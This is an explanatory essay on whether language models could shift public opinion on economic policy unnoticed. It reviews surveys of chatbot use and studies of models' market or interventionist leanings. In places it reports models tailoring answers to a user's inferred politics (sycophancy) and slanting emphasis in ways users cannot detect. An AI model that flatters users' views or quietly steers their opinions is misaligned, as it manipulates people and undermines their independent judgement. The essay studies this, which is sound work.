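# Could Language Models Gradually Shift Public Consensus on Economic Policy Without People Noticing?

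## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put ChatGPT alone at 700 million weekly users in September 2025. Most of what people ask has nothing to do with politics, but some of the political questions are about economic policy, such as whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, who ends up paying a tariff, how much debt a government can carry, or why the rent went up.

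Voters and parties disagree about economic policy, and economists sometimes do too. People used to get their answers from newspapers, broadcasters, unions, employers and each other, and these sources often contradicted one another. Now a handful of companies also supply answers, through language models that people consult in private. If those answers leaned the same way, even slightly, a society might change its views on rents, wages or trade without ever debating the change.

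Developers make a language model in two steps. First, they train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, from which it learns facts, phrasing and common explanations, including how economists, journalists and people on forums explain high rents. Then, in post-training, they reward the replies they want and discourage the rest. Whoever runs the product can also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see.

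### The claim

The claim is that language models in ordinary use move the consensus on economic policy in one direction, in steps too small for people to notice, and that the new view becomes accepted without anyone having won a public argument for it. Ordinary use means that people use the model for information, discussion or help with writing, and nobody has told it to persuade them.

A consensus on economic policy exists when most people in a society, or most of those who shape its policy, take it for granted that a policy is right or wrong. A politician who proposes the opposite then has to explain herself first. A majority in a poll is not enough, since the question of rent caps is still open when 55 percent of people support them.

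A change of opinion that reverses within hours cannot alter what a society takes for granted. For the claim to hold, the changes language models cause must last until people next vote, answer a pollster or advise a friend.

"Unnoticed" can mean several things. A user may not notice that an answer has a lean, a consistent tendency to favour one side of a contested question. Or she may notice the lean but not realise that her own view has moved. Or each person may suspect some influence, while nobody notices that the average view has drifted. The full claim covers all of these, but one can be true without the others, so an experiment that tests one does not settle the rest.

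Open debate would be missing because a chatbot gives each answer to one person. When a newspaper runs an editorial for rent caps, a landlords' association can read it and reply the next day, but the side losing ground to chatbot answers would have no text to rebut. Those answers may also be gone afterwards. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points out that researchers cannot find out later how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked it at the time.

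The claim can hold without anyone intending to shift opinion. A model's lean could come from the mix of text it learned from, or from a side effect of post-training. Propaganda, by contrast, has a sender with an aim, and campaigns do try to use chatbots that way. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), political operations now write web content specifically so that chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. Metaxa and Engler would object to calling a model's lean "accidental", since in their view AI companies make real choices about their models' politics. But deciding how balanced an answer should sound is very different from deciding to lower support for rent control.

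The claim could also hold even if chatbots made no factual errors. An answer about rents can be accurate in every sentence and still favor one side through what it puts first and what it leaves out. NPR reported that researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found at least one clear factual error in 5.1 percent of the election answers they collected in October 2026, but correcting such errors would not remove this kind of slant.

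Learning is harder to separate from unnoticed influence. Suppose a tenant reads in a model's answer that her city has added jobs much faster than homes, checks the numbers, and drops her support for a rent cap. The model has changed her mind, and nothing has gone wrong. It would be worrying if an equally accurate answer with a different emphasis would have led her to a different view, and she had no way of knowing that. Real conversations will mix learning with this kind of influence. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, told NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot may select points that reinforce a user's existing leaning: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Batista was talking about reinforcement, but the same can happen when an answer changes someone's position.

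### From one tenant's question to a shared view

A tenant whose landlord has just raised the rent by a tenth might ask a language model, "why are rents so high here?" Six things have to happen for her question to contribute to a gradual, unnoticed shift in public consensus on economic policy.

For the claim to hold, a great many people have to get their answers about economic policy from a language model. They can do this without opening a chatbot, since search engines now place an AI summary above their results.

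The answers also have to lean the same way. The tenant's answer might begin with a shortage of homes, go on to zoning rules and slow permits, and mention rent caps in the last line with a warning that they discourage building. That answer is market-oriented, meaning it expects good results from leaving outcomes to markets. An equally accurate answer could begin with landlords' power to set prices and the decline of public housebuilding, and treat a cap as relief for people who cannot wait ten years for new flats. That answer is intervention-oriented, meaning it expects good results from government action. If some tenants get the first and others the second, the effects cancel out, so the claim holds only if most tenants, on most models, get the same one.

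This assumption is less safe than it sounds, because chatbots adapt to their users. In Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team had 160 ChatGPT users ask their own accounts identical political questions, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. In these preliminary results, memory moved the answers slightly toward the user's own party. Such personalization would push people apart or keep their views where they are. Everyone would move in the same direction only if the answers also shared a common lean larger than the effect of personalization.

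Next, the answer has to shift her opinion, even if only slightly. She mildly favoured a cap before she asked, and now she is unsure. Her case alone cannot show that the model caused the change, since the rent rise itself might have made her reconsider. Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to talk with a model or to do something else, then compare the average opinion in the two groups. Because random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, a difference larger than chance alone would produce must come from the conversation.

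They often report the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, so that studies with different scales can be compared. In the Princeton team's study, turning memory on changed the slant of ChatGPT's answers by 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. That study measured ChatGPT's answers rather than people's opinions, but shifts in opinion can be measured in the same unit. If opinion on rent caps follows a bell curve and is evenly split, moving everyone by 0.1 SD in the same direction would switch about 4 people in 100 to the other side.

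She must also fail to notice the influence. This seems easy to imagine, since nobody told her to oppose rent control and she remembers having looked something up. In the Princeton audit too, the partisan differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Their sources and tone did not differ substantially, so a reader had little obvious reason to be suspicious.

For the claim to hold, changes in opinion have to last. Suppose a conversation with a language model changes a tenant's view of rent caps, and her city votes on one eight months later. By then she has heard from campaigners on both sides, talked to neighbours and perhaps received another rent increase. Retention is the share of the original change that remains when she votes. If it is close to zero, the conversation had little lasting effect on her view.

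The explanation also has to spread. She repeats the shortage explanation to a flatmate. A local reporter and a council member's aide have asked a model much the same question. Within a year or two she hears the explanation from people who never discussed it with each other, and she concludes that everyone knows it. Her perceived consensus, meaning her belief about what most others think, has now changed. Perceived consensus can influence even people who have never used a chatbot.

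If the tenant and everyone else notice that the answers lean to one side, opinion may shift just as much, but people can then argue about the shift, so the full claim fails. If any other condition fails, the shift itself is smaller. Slanted answers that nobody reads change no opinions, and a change limited to chatbot users is not yet a shared view.

### How many people are exposed

Exposure has the most data behind it of these conditions, though the data look contradictory at first. The data on general use are clear. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 49 percent said they use chatbots and 24 percent said they use them daily. In 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently, 33 percent said they used chatbots. Forty-two percent of all adults in the 2026 survey search for information with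 chatbots, and 13 percent get news from them. Sixty percent read the AI summaries above search results, so the tenant may well have read her answer there.

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for politics range from 8 percent to about 40 percent. The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a mid-October survey that asked people whether they were using chatbots to find information related to the 2026 elections. The high figure comes from a poll by the National Conference on Citizenship, a US nonprofit, with researchers from the Carter Center. The two figures can both be right because the second poll used a broader measure, counting everyone who had used AI for at least one election task. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* reports that 25 percent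 of people in that poll had used AI to learn about candidates for Congress or governor. Two weeks earlier, the share using AI for any election task had been 28 percent, and the share using it to learn about those candidates had been 14 percent. The approaching election may account for much of that rise, since a lasting change of habit within two weeks is hard to believe.

Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend just as much on how often someone must do so to be counted. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 4 percent of adults often got news from chatbots, 15 percent sometimes, 20 percent rarely and 61 percent never. The share who use chatbots for news could therefore be reported as 4, 19 or 39 percent, depending on the cut-off. Other polls give similar results once one accounts for their cut-offs. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026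 poll in which 39 percent had used AI to understand politics "at least rarely" and 46 percent had used it for news at least occasionally. In a May Gallup poll, reported in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), 7 percent relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) shows chatbot use for news rising from 6 percent in 2024 to 11 percent.

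Polls about intentions also vary. Metaxa and Engler cite a February poll in which 39 percent of voters thought they were at least somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections, while *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) put the share planning to seek political information from chatbots at 15 percent.

The relevant figure depends on how the influence works. If a single answer can have a lasting effect, any contact matters, and the figures near 40 percent apply. If it takes many answers over months, only habitual users matter, and they were fewer than one adult in ten in mid-2026.

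The tenant might not appear in any of these polls, however, because she was not following the news or preparing to vote. A better measure would be the share of all conversations that concern economic policy, but none seems to have been published. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) comes closest. It classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025, and found political content in 3.9 percent of them. Of the political messages, 65 percent asked for information or an explanation, and only 9 percent voiced an opinion or argued. Most of these messages were therefore attempts to look something up, which is the situation the claim describes.

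Zu's categories do not isolate economic policy. One covers welfare, taxation, labour and redistribution, but a question about tariffs or a rent law could just as easily fall under general public policy. The tenant's question might not count as political because it mentions no government, although a good answer would discuss policy extensively. The collections also contain only conversations that people agreed to release or chose to share, and Zu warns against treating them as representative of all users. The companies could produce better estimates, but they do not estimate political content in the usage reports that Zu compares.

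About 3 percent of the user messages in Zu's collections were political, and Zu quotes an OpenAI figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If the same proportion held across those messages, which nobody has shown, a rough guess is that people were sending ChatGPT about half a billion political messages a week.

Exposure on its own moves nothing, of course. The size of a shift in a population's average opinion is roughly a product:

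shift = share of people exposed × average effect on each × retention × amplification

Amplification is the ratio of the final shift in average opinion to the shift the model causes directly, so a value of 1 means that nothing spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of adults read an answer about rents that leans one way, that it moves each of them by 0.1 SD, and that half of that shift lasts but none of it spreads. The average then moves by 0.03 SD, enough to move about 1 person in 100 from one side of an evenly split question to the other. With 13 percent exposed, the figure is about 1 in 400. Neither change would stand out in an ordinary poll, since Verasight's, with 1,690 respondents, has a margin of error of 2.8 points. A shift of this size could therefore go unnoticed simply because it is small. It would become important only if it recurred and added up, or if amplification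 were well above 1.

### Why economic policy might be open to this, and why it might resist

The average effect may vary by subject. Most adults know what they think about abortion or gun control, but many have little more than an inclination about whether a rent cap reduces the number of flats to let. They cannot check by looking around, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the cap, so they have reason to rely on whoever explains the matter clearly.

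Public opinion also has a lot of room to move. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared a panel of 41 economists at leading US universities with representative samples of about 1,000 American households on 19 questions of policy and economics. The share agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average. About 93 percent of the economists thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel standards for cars, compared with 23 percent of the public. Similarly, 95 percent of the economists thought the NAFTA trade agreement had left Americans better off on average, compared with 46 percent of the public. But 76 percent of the public thought "Buy American" rules helped manufacturing employment, compared with 11 percent of the economists. Politics explained little of this gap, which was still 30 points when the economists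 were compared only with Democrats who trusted markets, the group whose general attitudes were closest to their own.

None of the 19 questions concerned rents. But if a model had learned the economists' side of such disagreements and repeated it, it would be trying to shift opinions that are far from its own answers. The direction would vary by topic, since these economists sounded market-oriented on trade but gave the 2009 stimulus more credit for reducing unemployment than the public did. Finding out whether models do lean, and which way, requires measurement.

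The same study also gives reason to doubt that people are easily persuaded, which may help explain why a wide gap has lasted. For three of the questions, Sapienza and Zingales told respondents in one survey wave that nearly all economic experts agreed on the answer, and compared them with respondents in an earlier or later wave who had not been told. Support for the carbon tax was 26 percent among those who were told and 23 percent among those who were not. Agreement that NAFTA had been good for Americans was 51 percent instead of 46. Every economist on the panel agreed that stock prices are hard to predict, but public agreement was lower among those told of the experts' view, at 42 percent instead of 55.

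These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because something else might have changed between the waves. A 3-point difference between samples of that size could also easily be due to chance. Still, a large effect from a bare report of expert consensus should have shown up.

The answers to their follow-up questions suggest why it did not. Seventy percent of the public already expected fuel standards to make cars more expensive, so most people understood the trade-off and still preferred the standards. When Sapienza and Zingales asked supporters of the standards whether they would switch if the government promised to offset a gasoline tax by cutting other taxes, 17 percent said yes. About half of those who would not switch did not believe the government would keep its promise. The economists had assumed it would, or at least had not let doubt about it affect their answers.

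I don't think this necessarily counts against the claim. One more voice repeating a conclusion won't persuade people who reject the assumptions behind it, but I think it is a mistake to treat a language model as just one more voice.

Besides reporting what experts think, a chatbot explains their reasons at length and can respond when a tenant objects that landlords will pocket the savings. Testing whether the extra explanation makes a difference requires experiments with actual conversations.

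The study also shows how an accurate answer can mislead. Ninety-two percent of the economists agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53 percent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Public agreement was nearly the same for both statements, at 46 and 43 percent. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists take such a question literally, while other people interpret it more broadly, as being about whether the policy was worthwhile. Anyone who reported only the first result would be accurate but could leave readers believing that economists had endorsed the stimulus. A model that summarised the research this way could give readers that impression many times a day.

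Party loyalty is probably the strongest limit on how far language models could shift opinion. Once a party has made rent control or tariffs part of its identity, its voters already have a position before they ask a chatbot, and they have a reason to distrust a chatbot that contradicts it. Many people already distrust chatbots. Lebanon24 reported that only about 22 percent of respondents in the Carter Center poll had much confidence that AI would give neutral information about candidates. Language models could shift opinion more on obscure questions where parties have not taken sides.

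Personal interest also makes people harder to persuade. Of the people who thought NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off, 20 percent said they thought so because they were worse off themselves. Without a rent cap, a tenant pays more every month, whatever the cap would do to construction in the long run, and a landlord reading the same answer from a model has the opposite interest.

Direct experience protects people better against false claims about their own circumstances than against false claims about the causes. No chatbot will convince a tenant that her rent is low, or a laid-off machinist that jobs are plentiful in his town. But a rent bill doesn't explain why the rent is so high, so the tenant still has to ask someone.

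## Do language models lean one way on economic policy?

Researchers have measured this and reached different results. In April 2026, one team reported that most models are more accurate when the evidence favours government action than when it favours markets. A month earlier, another team had reported that models' votes on policy questions match market-oriented economists slightly more often than interventionist ones. Both findings can be right because the teams measured different things. A model may predict the wrong effect from a rent cap, agree more with one school of economists, or give more weight to this year's rents than to the next decade's supply of flats. Each of these would tilt the answer a tenant reads, but not necessarily in the same direction.

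### Predicting what a policy does

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models to predict the results of published research. The questions come from the same group's earlier paper, *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which extracted 10,490 findings from 2,595 empirical papers. All of those papers first appeared in a well-known working-paper series and were later published in one of eight leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and the direction of the effect (positive, negative, not significant or mixed). Each model is given the first three and has to predict the direction. One question describes a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession.

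Most findings of this kind don't divide people politically. Someone who trusts markets and someone who trusts governments both expect an oil price shock to raise inflation, but they expect different things from a minimum wage or a corporate tax. To pick out the contested findings, Lee and colleagues asked four models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, which direction each side would expect, without showing them the result. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, and the published result matched one of them in 878 of those cases. Members of the same model families then took the test, which is awkward, but two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications, and one accepted about 94 percent and the other about 98 percent.

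The average model was right 70.3 percent of the time when the published result was the one an interventionist would expect, and 59.8 percent of the time when it was the one a market-oriented person would expect, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. The gap was 8.5 points for the 13 closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, and 14.2 points for the seven open ones, which anyone can download. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the interventionist side. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did better on the market side by 3.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points. With 878 questions, a single model's gap has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so these three showed no clear lean either way.

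The wording of the question made little difference. Lee and colleagues tested five other wordings on 16 of the models, and the gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for the closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for the open ones. Showing a model one solved example first didn't reliably remove the gap either.

The gap varied a lot by subject. It was 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade. But the ranking of subjects is much less certain than the overall gap, because these figures rest on few findings (101 for healthcare and 38 for trade). Housing has no category of its own in this breakdown, so there is no figure for the tenant's question.

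Suppose a model tells a user that a housing subsidy lowered rents in some city, when the study of that city found that it raised them. The user would struggle to spot this kind of error. Lee and colleagues point out, using the minimum wage as their example, that people are likely to take such a sentence as a summary of the evidence. The user would then have no reason to discount it as they might an opinion.

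### How much of the gap is a lean?

Of the 878 published findings, 57.7 percent came out the way an interventionist would expect. Among the models' predictions that fitted one side or the other, the share was 59.5 percent. Taken together, the models' answers were only slightly more interventionist than the published findings.

An accuracy gap can still arise because models guess. Suppose a student knows fewer than half the answers on a true-or-false exam but has heard that 58 percent of the statements are true. If she guesses "true" 58 percent of the time, she will get a larger share of the true statements right than of the false ones. She is making sensible use of what she knows about the exam, and it would be odd to call that prejudice.

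A rough estimate from the published averages is that two-thirds of the 10.5-point accuracy gap comes from following the base rate, meaning how often each kind of result occurs in the journals, and one-third comes from choosing interventionist answers more often than that. The averages are consistent with a hypothetical model that reliably answers 42 percent of the contested questions correctly, gives an answer that suits neither side on 12 percent, and guesses on the other 46 percent, choosing the interventionist answer in 61 percent of its guesses. If it chose that answer at the journals' rate of 57.7 percent instead, its accuracy gap would be about 7 points. Real models' answers don't divide so cleanly into reliable answers and guesses, so the true split could be quite different.

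Lee and colleagues' checks don't rule out this explanation. They matched 352 interventionist results with 352 market-oriented ones of the same subject and difficulty, and a gap of 9.5 points remained. But a model that has learned the journals' balance in training applies it even to an evenly divided set of questions. The second check adjusted for the direction of each result, because the models do better on positive effects than on negative ones (78 against 64 percent correct in the *EconCausal* tests). This reduced the estimated interventionist advantage by about a tenth.

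The base rate can't explain the difference between models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each got about 70 percent of the 878 questions right, so they presumably had to guess about equally often. Yet GPT-5.2 had a gap of 10.2 points toward intervention and Opus had a gap of 3.3 points the other way, so at least one of them must lean relative to the journals.

Lee and colleagues concede that leading journals may favour some questions and results over others, so 57.7 percent need not be the share of contested policies that really work as interventionists expect. If that figure is too high, a model that tracks the literature perfectly would still pass on the journals' tilt towards intervention.

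Lee and colleagues report that when a study had found no significant effect, models predicted this correctly only 19 percent of the time. This was the models' most common failure, and it had no political direction. Someone who asks about a policy found to have no significant effect is therefore likely to be told that it had a positive or negative one.

### Agreement with economists

In *Silicon Experts* (March 2026), Gürdal and Torul compared models' answers with economists' opinions rather than with published results. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek to respond to 885 statements about economics and policy. Between 2011 and 2026, 179 leading academic economists had responded to the same statements on panels run by the Clark Center for Global Markets, the successor to the panel that Sapienza and Zingales used. The models picked the economists' most common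 answer 45 percent (Grok 4.1) to 65 percent (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time.

The models take a side more readily than economists do, but they avoid strong words. They chose "uncertain" in 12.5 percent of their answers, compared with 26 percent for economists who answered, and disagreed with a statement 27 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent. Agreement was closer, with 60 percent of the models' answers and 57 percent of the economists' either agreeing or strongly agreeing. These percentages exclude the 17.9 percent of cases in which economists abstained or had no opinion, which the models could not do. Economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1 percent of all cases, and models did so in 0.1 percent. The use of "uncertain" varied by developer, from fewer than 1 percent of the statements for Grok 4.1 to a third for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

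This readiness to take sides could affect consensus whichever side a model takes. If a quarter of economists who answer are unsure about a policy and a chatbot simply says that it works, readers will think the question is more settled than it is. Gürdal and Torul also found that models match the economists' most common answer less often when the economists disagree, so the models' answers are least reliable on disputed policies.

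The researchers looked for a political direction by checking whether a model's votes matched some economists more often than others. They counted economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as market-oriented, and economists at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as interventionist. These labels are crude, since plenty of people at each place would object to them. Thirteen of the 15 models matched the Chicago and Hoover economists significantly more often than economists with neither affiliation. But most of the leading models reported in detail also matched the Harvard, MIT and Berkeley economists more often than the unaffiliated ones, so the first result does not by itself show a strong market-oriented lean.

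When Gürdal and Torul compared the two groups, the market-oriented one came out ahead in only 10 of the 15 models. A fair coin tossed 15 times comes up heads at least 10 times in about 15 percent of trials, and these models tend to give the same answers, which makes 10 out of 15 even less surprising. The differences are small. Among the five leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, with an advantage of 3.8 points for the market-oriented group and 1.9 points for the interventionist one. GPT-5.2 showed almost no difference between them.

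The paper's abstract describes this market-oriented lean as part of the models' reasoning, but the comparison uses their votes. Gürdal and Torul also analyzed the sentence or two each model wrote to justify its vote, and that analysis points the opposite way. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for every possible answer to every statement, then estimated each model's position from how closely its own explanation resembled the samples. They also had Claude imitate the economists Daron Acemoglu and John Cochrane, whom they class as interventionist and market-oriented, respectively. On the 346 statements where the two imitations clearly disagreed, the explanations of 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imitation Acemoglu.

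The votes are better evidence than this exercise, which relied on Claude's idea of the two economists, neither of whom took part. The method for reading positions out of explanations is also noisy. Positions estimated this way matched the economists' most common answer 28 to 38 percent of the time, well below the match for votes, and differed from the model's own vote by an average of 0.6 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The safest conclusion from the study is that the models' votes are close to those of mainstream American economists, with at most a slight tilt toward markets. All 15 models matched the US panel better than the European one.

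In *Revealed Preferences*, Coupé (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT questions from several surveys of economists. The older version, GPT-3.5, gave strong, one-sided answers, while GPT-4o answered much more like an average economist. Coupé also found little evidence that wide use of GPT-4o could narrow the gap between economists and the public, which Sapienza and Zingales had put at 35 points.

The consensus among economists, against which a model's lean can be judged, has also shifted. Marginal Revolution's *The new consensus of economists is further to the left* (2022) reproduces the summary of a paper by Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra Perez, who compared surveys of American economists over four decades. They found growing agreement that governments should use spending and taxes to steer the economy, and broad support for policies that reduce inequality. A model that matched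 the views of today's economists would therefore look more interventionist than one that matched those of economists in the 1980s.

Whether a language model leans one way depends on whose views we compare it with, but its effect on opinion doesn't depend on that comparison. A model's answer changes a tenant's view because it differs from what she already thinks, whether or not it also differs from what economists think.

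### Which outcomes count for more

A model asked what a government should do has to judge which effects matter, even if it predicts every effect correctly. To isolate that judgment in *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) supplied the forecasts himself. He told GPT-4o mini that it was a minister or central bank governor deciding on fiscal stimulus, interest rates, trade, taxes or regulation. He gave it a high or low forecast for each of seven outcomes and asked it to score adopting the policy from 0 to 100. He ran every combination 100 times to work out how much each forecast moved the score.

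In the July 2025 version, a forecast of high unemployment lowered the score by 16 points. Environmental harm and higher inequality each lowered it by 14, a greater risk of bank stress by 13, higher public debt by 9 and higher inflation by 7. Higher growth raised it by only 3. He repeated the stimulus scenario with four more models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and unemployment had the largest effect in all of them, ranging from 12 to 42 points.

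The growth result was fragile, perhaps because the two growth forecasts were close together and both favorable. "High" growth meant 2 percentage points above the existing forecast, and "low" growth meant 0.5 points above it. The inequality forecasts were much further apart. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rose by 2 points in one and fell by 2 in the other. If Chupilkin had chosen a recession for the low-growth case, growth would presumably have counted for more. In the revised version of December 2025, Chupilkin reports that most models strongly prefer high growth, low unemployment and low inequality to low inflation and low public debt. The revision therefore upheld the result for unemployment and inequality but reversed the one for growth.

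Chupilkin calls these preferences left of centre. Giving more weight to jobs and inequality than to debt and inflation fits that description in most countries. But the July version included no human respondents, so the models may simply share a view common among voters or finance ministers. The experiment does show that a model asked for a recommendation applies its own weights, which the person asking never sees.

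### How the results fit together

A model could correctly predict that raising the minimum wage will cost a few jobs in a particular region, and agree with most economists on the Clark Center's panel about the size of that loss. It could still recommend the increase because the scores it gives to lower inequality outweigh those it gives to the lost jobs. Lee and colleagues would record no lean here, Gürdal and Torul would record agreement with the mainstream, and Chupilkin would record a lean to the left.

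The statements in the economists' panels mix facts with judgements. All 15 models matched the economists less often on statements about what "should" happen than on statements about what does happen, by between 3 and 16 points, so models and economists probably disagree most about values.

The two spring 2026 studies agree better on the models they share than the headlines suggest. Both tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1, though one used Grok's Fast version. GPT-5.2 is the most interventionist of the three in Lee and colleagues, followed by Grok and then Claude, and the order is the same in Gürdal and Torul. Three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so this is only a hint that both studies measured something real about each model.

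Tests of general politics also raise doubt about whether a lean on a questionnaire carries over to concrete decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of a Swiss voting guide and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models tended to agree more with politicians further to the left. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, and the left-wing lean largely disappeared. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike, which looks like a bias toward the status quo. For economic policy, this would mean that a model that favors redistribution in general might still advise against a specific wealth tax.

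The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on three questionnaires when the prompt gave no hint about the asker, but moved right when the asker appeared to be a conservative Republican. The shift toward conservatives was eight times as large as the shift toward the other side. The models may already treat an unidentified questioner as left-leaning, perhaps because people who give chatbots political quizzes often are. If so, part of the measured lean would come from models adjusting their answers to suit researchers, and conservative users would see less of it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) treats the left-libertarian scores of larger models as a tendency rather than proof of a fixed preference.

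### Do different companies' models lean alike?

A common shift needs a common lean across companies, or else one company with most of the users.

Gürdal and Torul found that two models gave the same answer to 69.4 percent of the statements on average, while two economists did so for 39.1 percent. Part of the gap arises because models hardly ever use the ends of the scale, which leaves fewer answers to differ over. If answers were drawn at random in the same overall proportions, two models would agree about 44 percent of the time and two economists about 28 percent. Even allowing for this, the models are much more alike than the economists. On the one-third of statements that divided economists most, two models still agreed 61 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two economists.

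Models from the same company agreed only slightly more often than models from different companies (70.8 percent of the time versus 69.2 percent). A tenant who checks ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's gets a much less useful second opinion than she would from a second economist, though she may not realize it.

Models that give similar answers overall can still lean different ways on the contested questions. The table shows Lee and colleagues' results for one of the newest or largest models they tested from each company.

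| Company | Model | Correct when the result was interventionist (%) | Correct when the result was market-oriented (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1 | 75.5 | +1.6 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5 | 58.2 | +17.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 32B | 72.2 | 57.1 | +15.0 |

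Three of the four closed models have no clear gap, though some of their predecessors had large ones, such as 16.6 points for Grok 3 mini and 9.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lee and colleagues note that the newest releases were moving toward the market side. For Gemini, the shift may simply reflect better knowledge and less guessing, since the newer model answered about 83 percent of the 878 questions correctly. On this evidence, earlier models shared an interventionist lean in their factual predictions, but it was becoming less widely shared by early 2026.

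But users are not spread evenly across companies. *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, gives market shares by website traffic of 53.9 percent for ChatGPT, 27.9 for Gemini, 9.2 for Claude and 2.4 for Grok. If the four closed models in the table answered questions in these proportions, the average gap would be about 5 points, nearly all of it from ChatGPT. One company's lean could thus shift the average answer even if its competitors had none, and a single update to ChatGPT could remove most of that lean or reverse it.

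The Washington Post found similar differences on general politics in June 2026, when it put contentious political questions to six models and checked which side's arguments each answer contained. Business Today reports that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, Anthropic's in 43 percent and Google's in 7 percent. Google's model gave both sides' arguments in nearly all its other answers, and Anthropic's did so in 57 percent of its answers. Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers, only right-leaning arguments in 33 percent and both in 27 percent. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.5 and adds that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers.

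These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, Grok's lean to the left amounted to two answers, while OpenAI's model gave 24 answers with only left-leaning arguments and one with only right-leaning arguments. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that all the chatbots leaned left, but the lean of Google's model would also have been only two answers.

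Tests of models from the second half of 2026 suggest that different companies' models have moved further apart politically, at least on elections. In October, IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* described a study in which Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent, and the two picked the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

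Choosing between candidates in a forced-choice test is very different from answering a question about rents, and in the initial test the consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose. What the models looked up before answering is more relevant to economic policy. GPT-6.1 Sol searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A model that brings up taxes when someone asks about a candidate gives economic policy a different role in the decision than one that brings up abortion, even if both describe the tax plans accurately.

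Much of Grok's lean may also have come from web search. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, repeated 30 of the races with search turned off. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol still picked the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. So two models can end up on opposite sides once they read different websites, even if training gave them fairly similar leans, or gave one a strong lean and the other little.

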